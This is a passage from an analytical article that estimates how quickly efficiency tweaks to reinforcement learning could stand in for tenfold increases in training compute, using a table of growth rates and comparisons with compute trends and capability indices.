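Ord expected that developers might scale reinforcement learning up by another 10 or 100 times after GPT-5 before it became too expensive. How long tweaks would take to replace such an increase depends on how quickly they accumulate. The table applies Ord's slope to four possible rates.

| Yearly gain in reinforcement learning efficiency | AIME points a year | Years to match a tenfold increase in compute |
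|---|---|---|
| 1.05×, if published tweaks add almost nothing | 0.3 | 47 |
| 1.24×, as Patel and Han found for pre-training recipes | 1.4 | 11 |
| 2×, if one new recipe a year halves the compute | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 3×, Anthropic's informal figure for post-training | 7.2 | 2.1 |

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for leading models at 5× a year. If reinforcement learning compute grew at that rate, that growth would add about 10.5 points a year. OpenAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 took only about seven months.

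If published tweaks count for almost nothing, the fast gains should therefore last only as long as developers can keep increasing compute, unless better data or a new method takes over. Counting whole recipes gives a more hopeful forecast, since one good recipe a year would replace a tenfold increase in compute about every three years, which would soften a slowdown but not prevent it. On the stability argument, safeguards help developers use larger compute budgets productively, but developers still have to obtain the compute. Algorithmic work could likely sustain something close to the recent pace only if developers have strong methods they haven't disclosed.

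The expected slowdown has not appeared so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that it would come in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's index of leading models' capabilities was still rising by 14 points a year, as it had since the first reasoning models. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. The index doesn't separate the effects of better reinforcement learning algorithms from those of more compute, better data or stronger base models, so its continued rise doesn't favour any one way of counting tweaks.

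AI assistance could change the rates in the table by making it much easier to invent tweaks and try them on small models, but long tests would still need a lot of compute. A run as long as Meta's leave-one-out ablations takes 16,000 GPU-hours, and testing 100 tweaks that way would use more compute than Xiaomi's $2.6 million training run.
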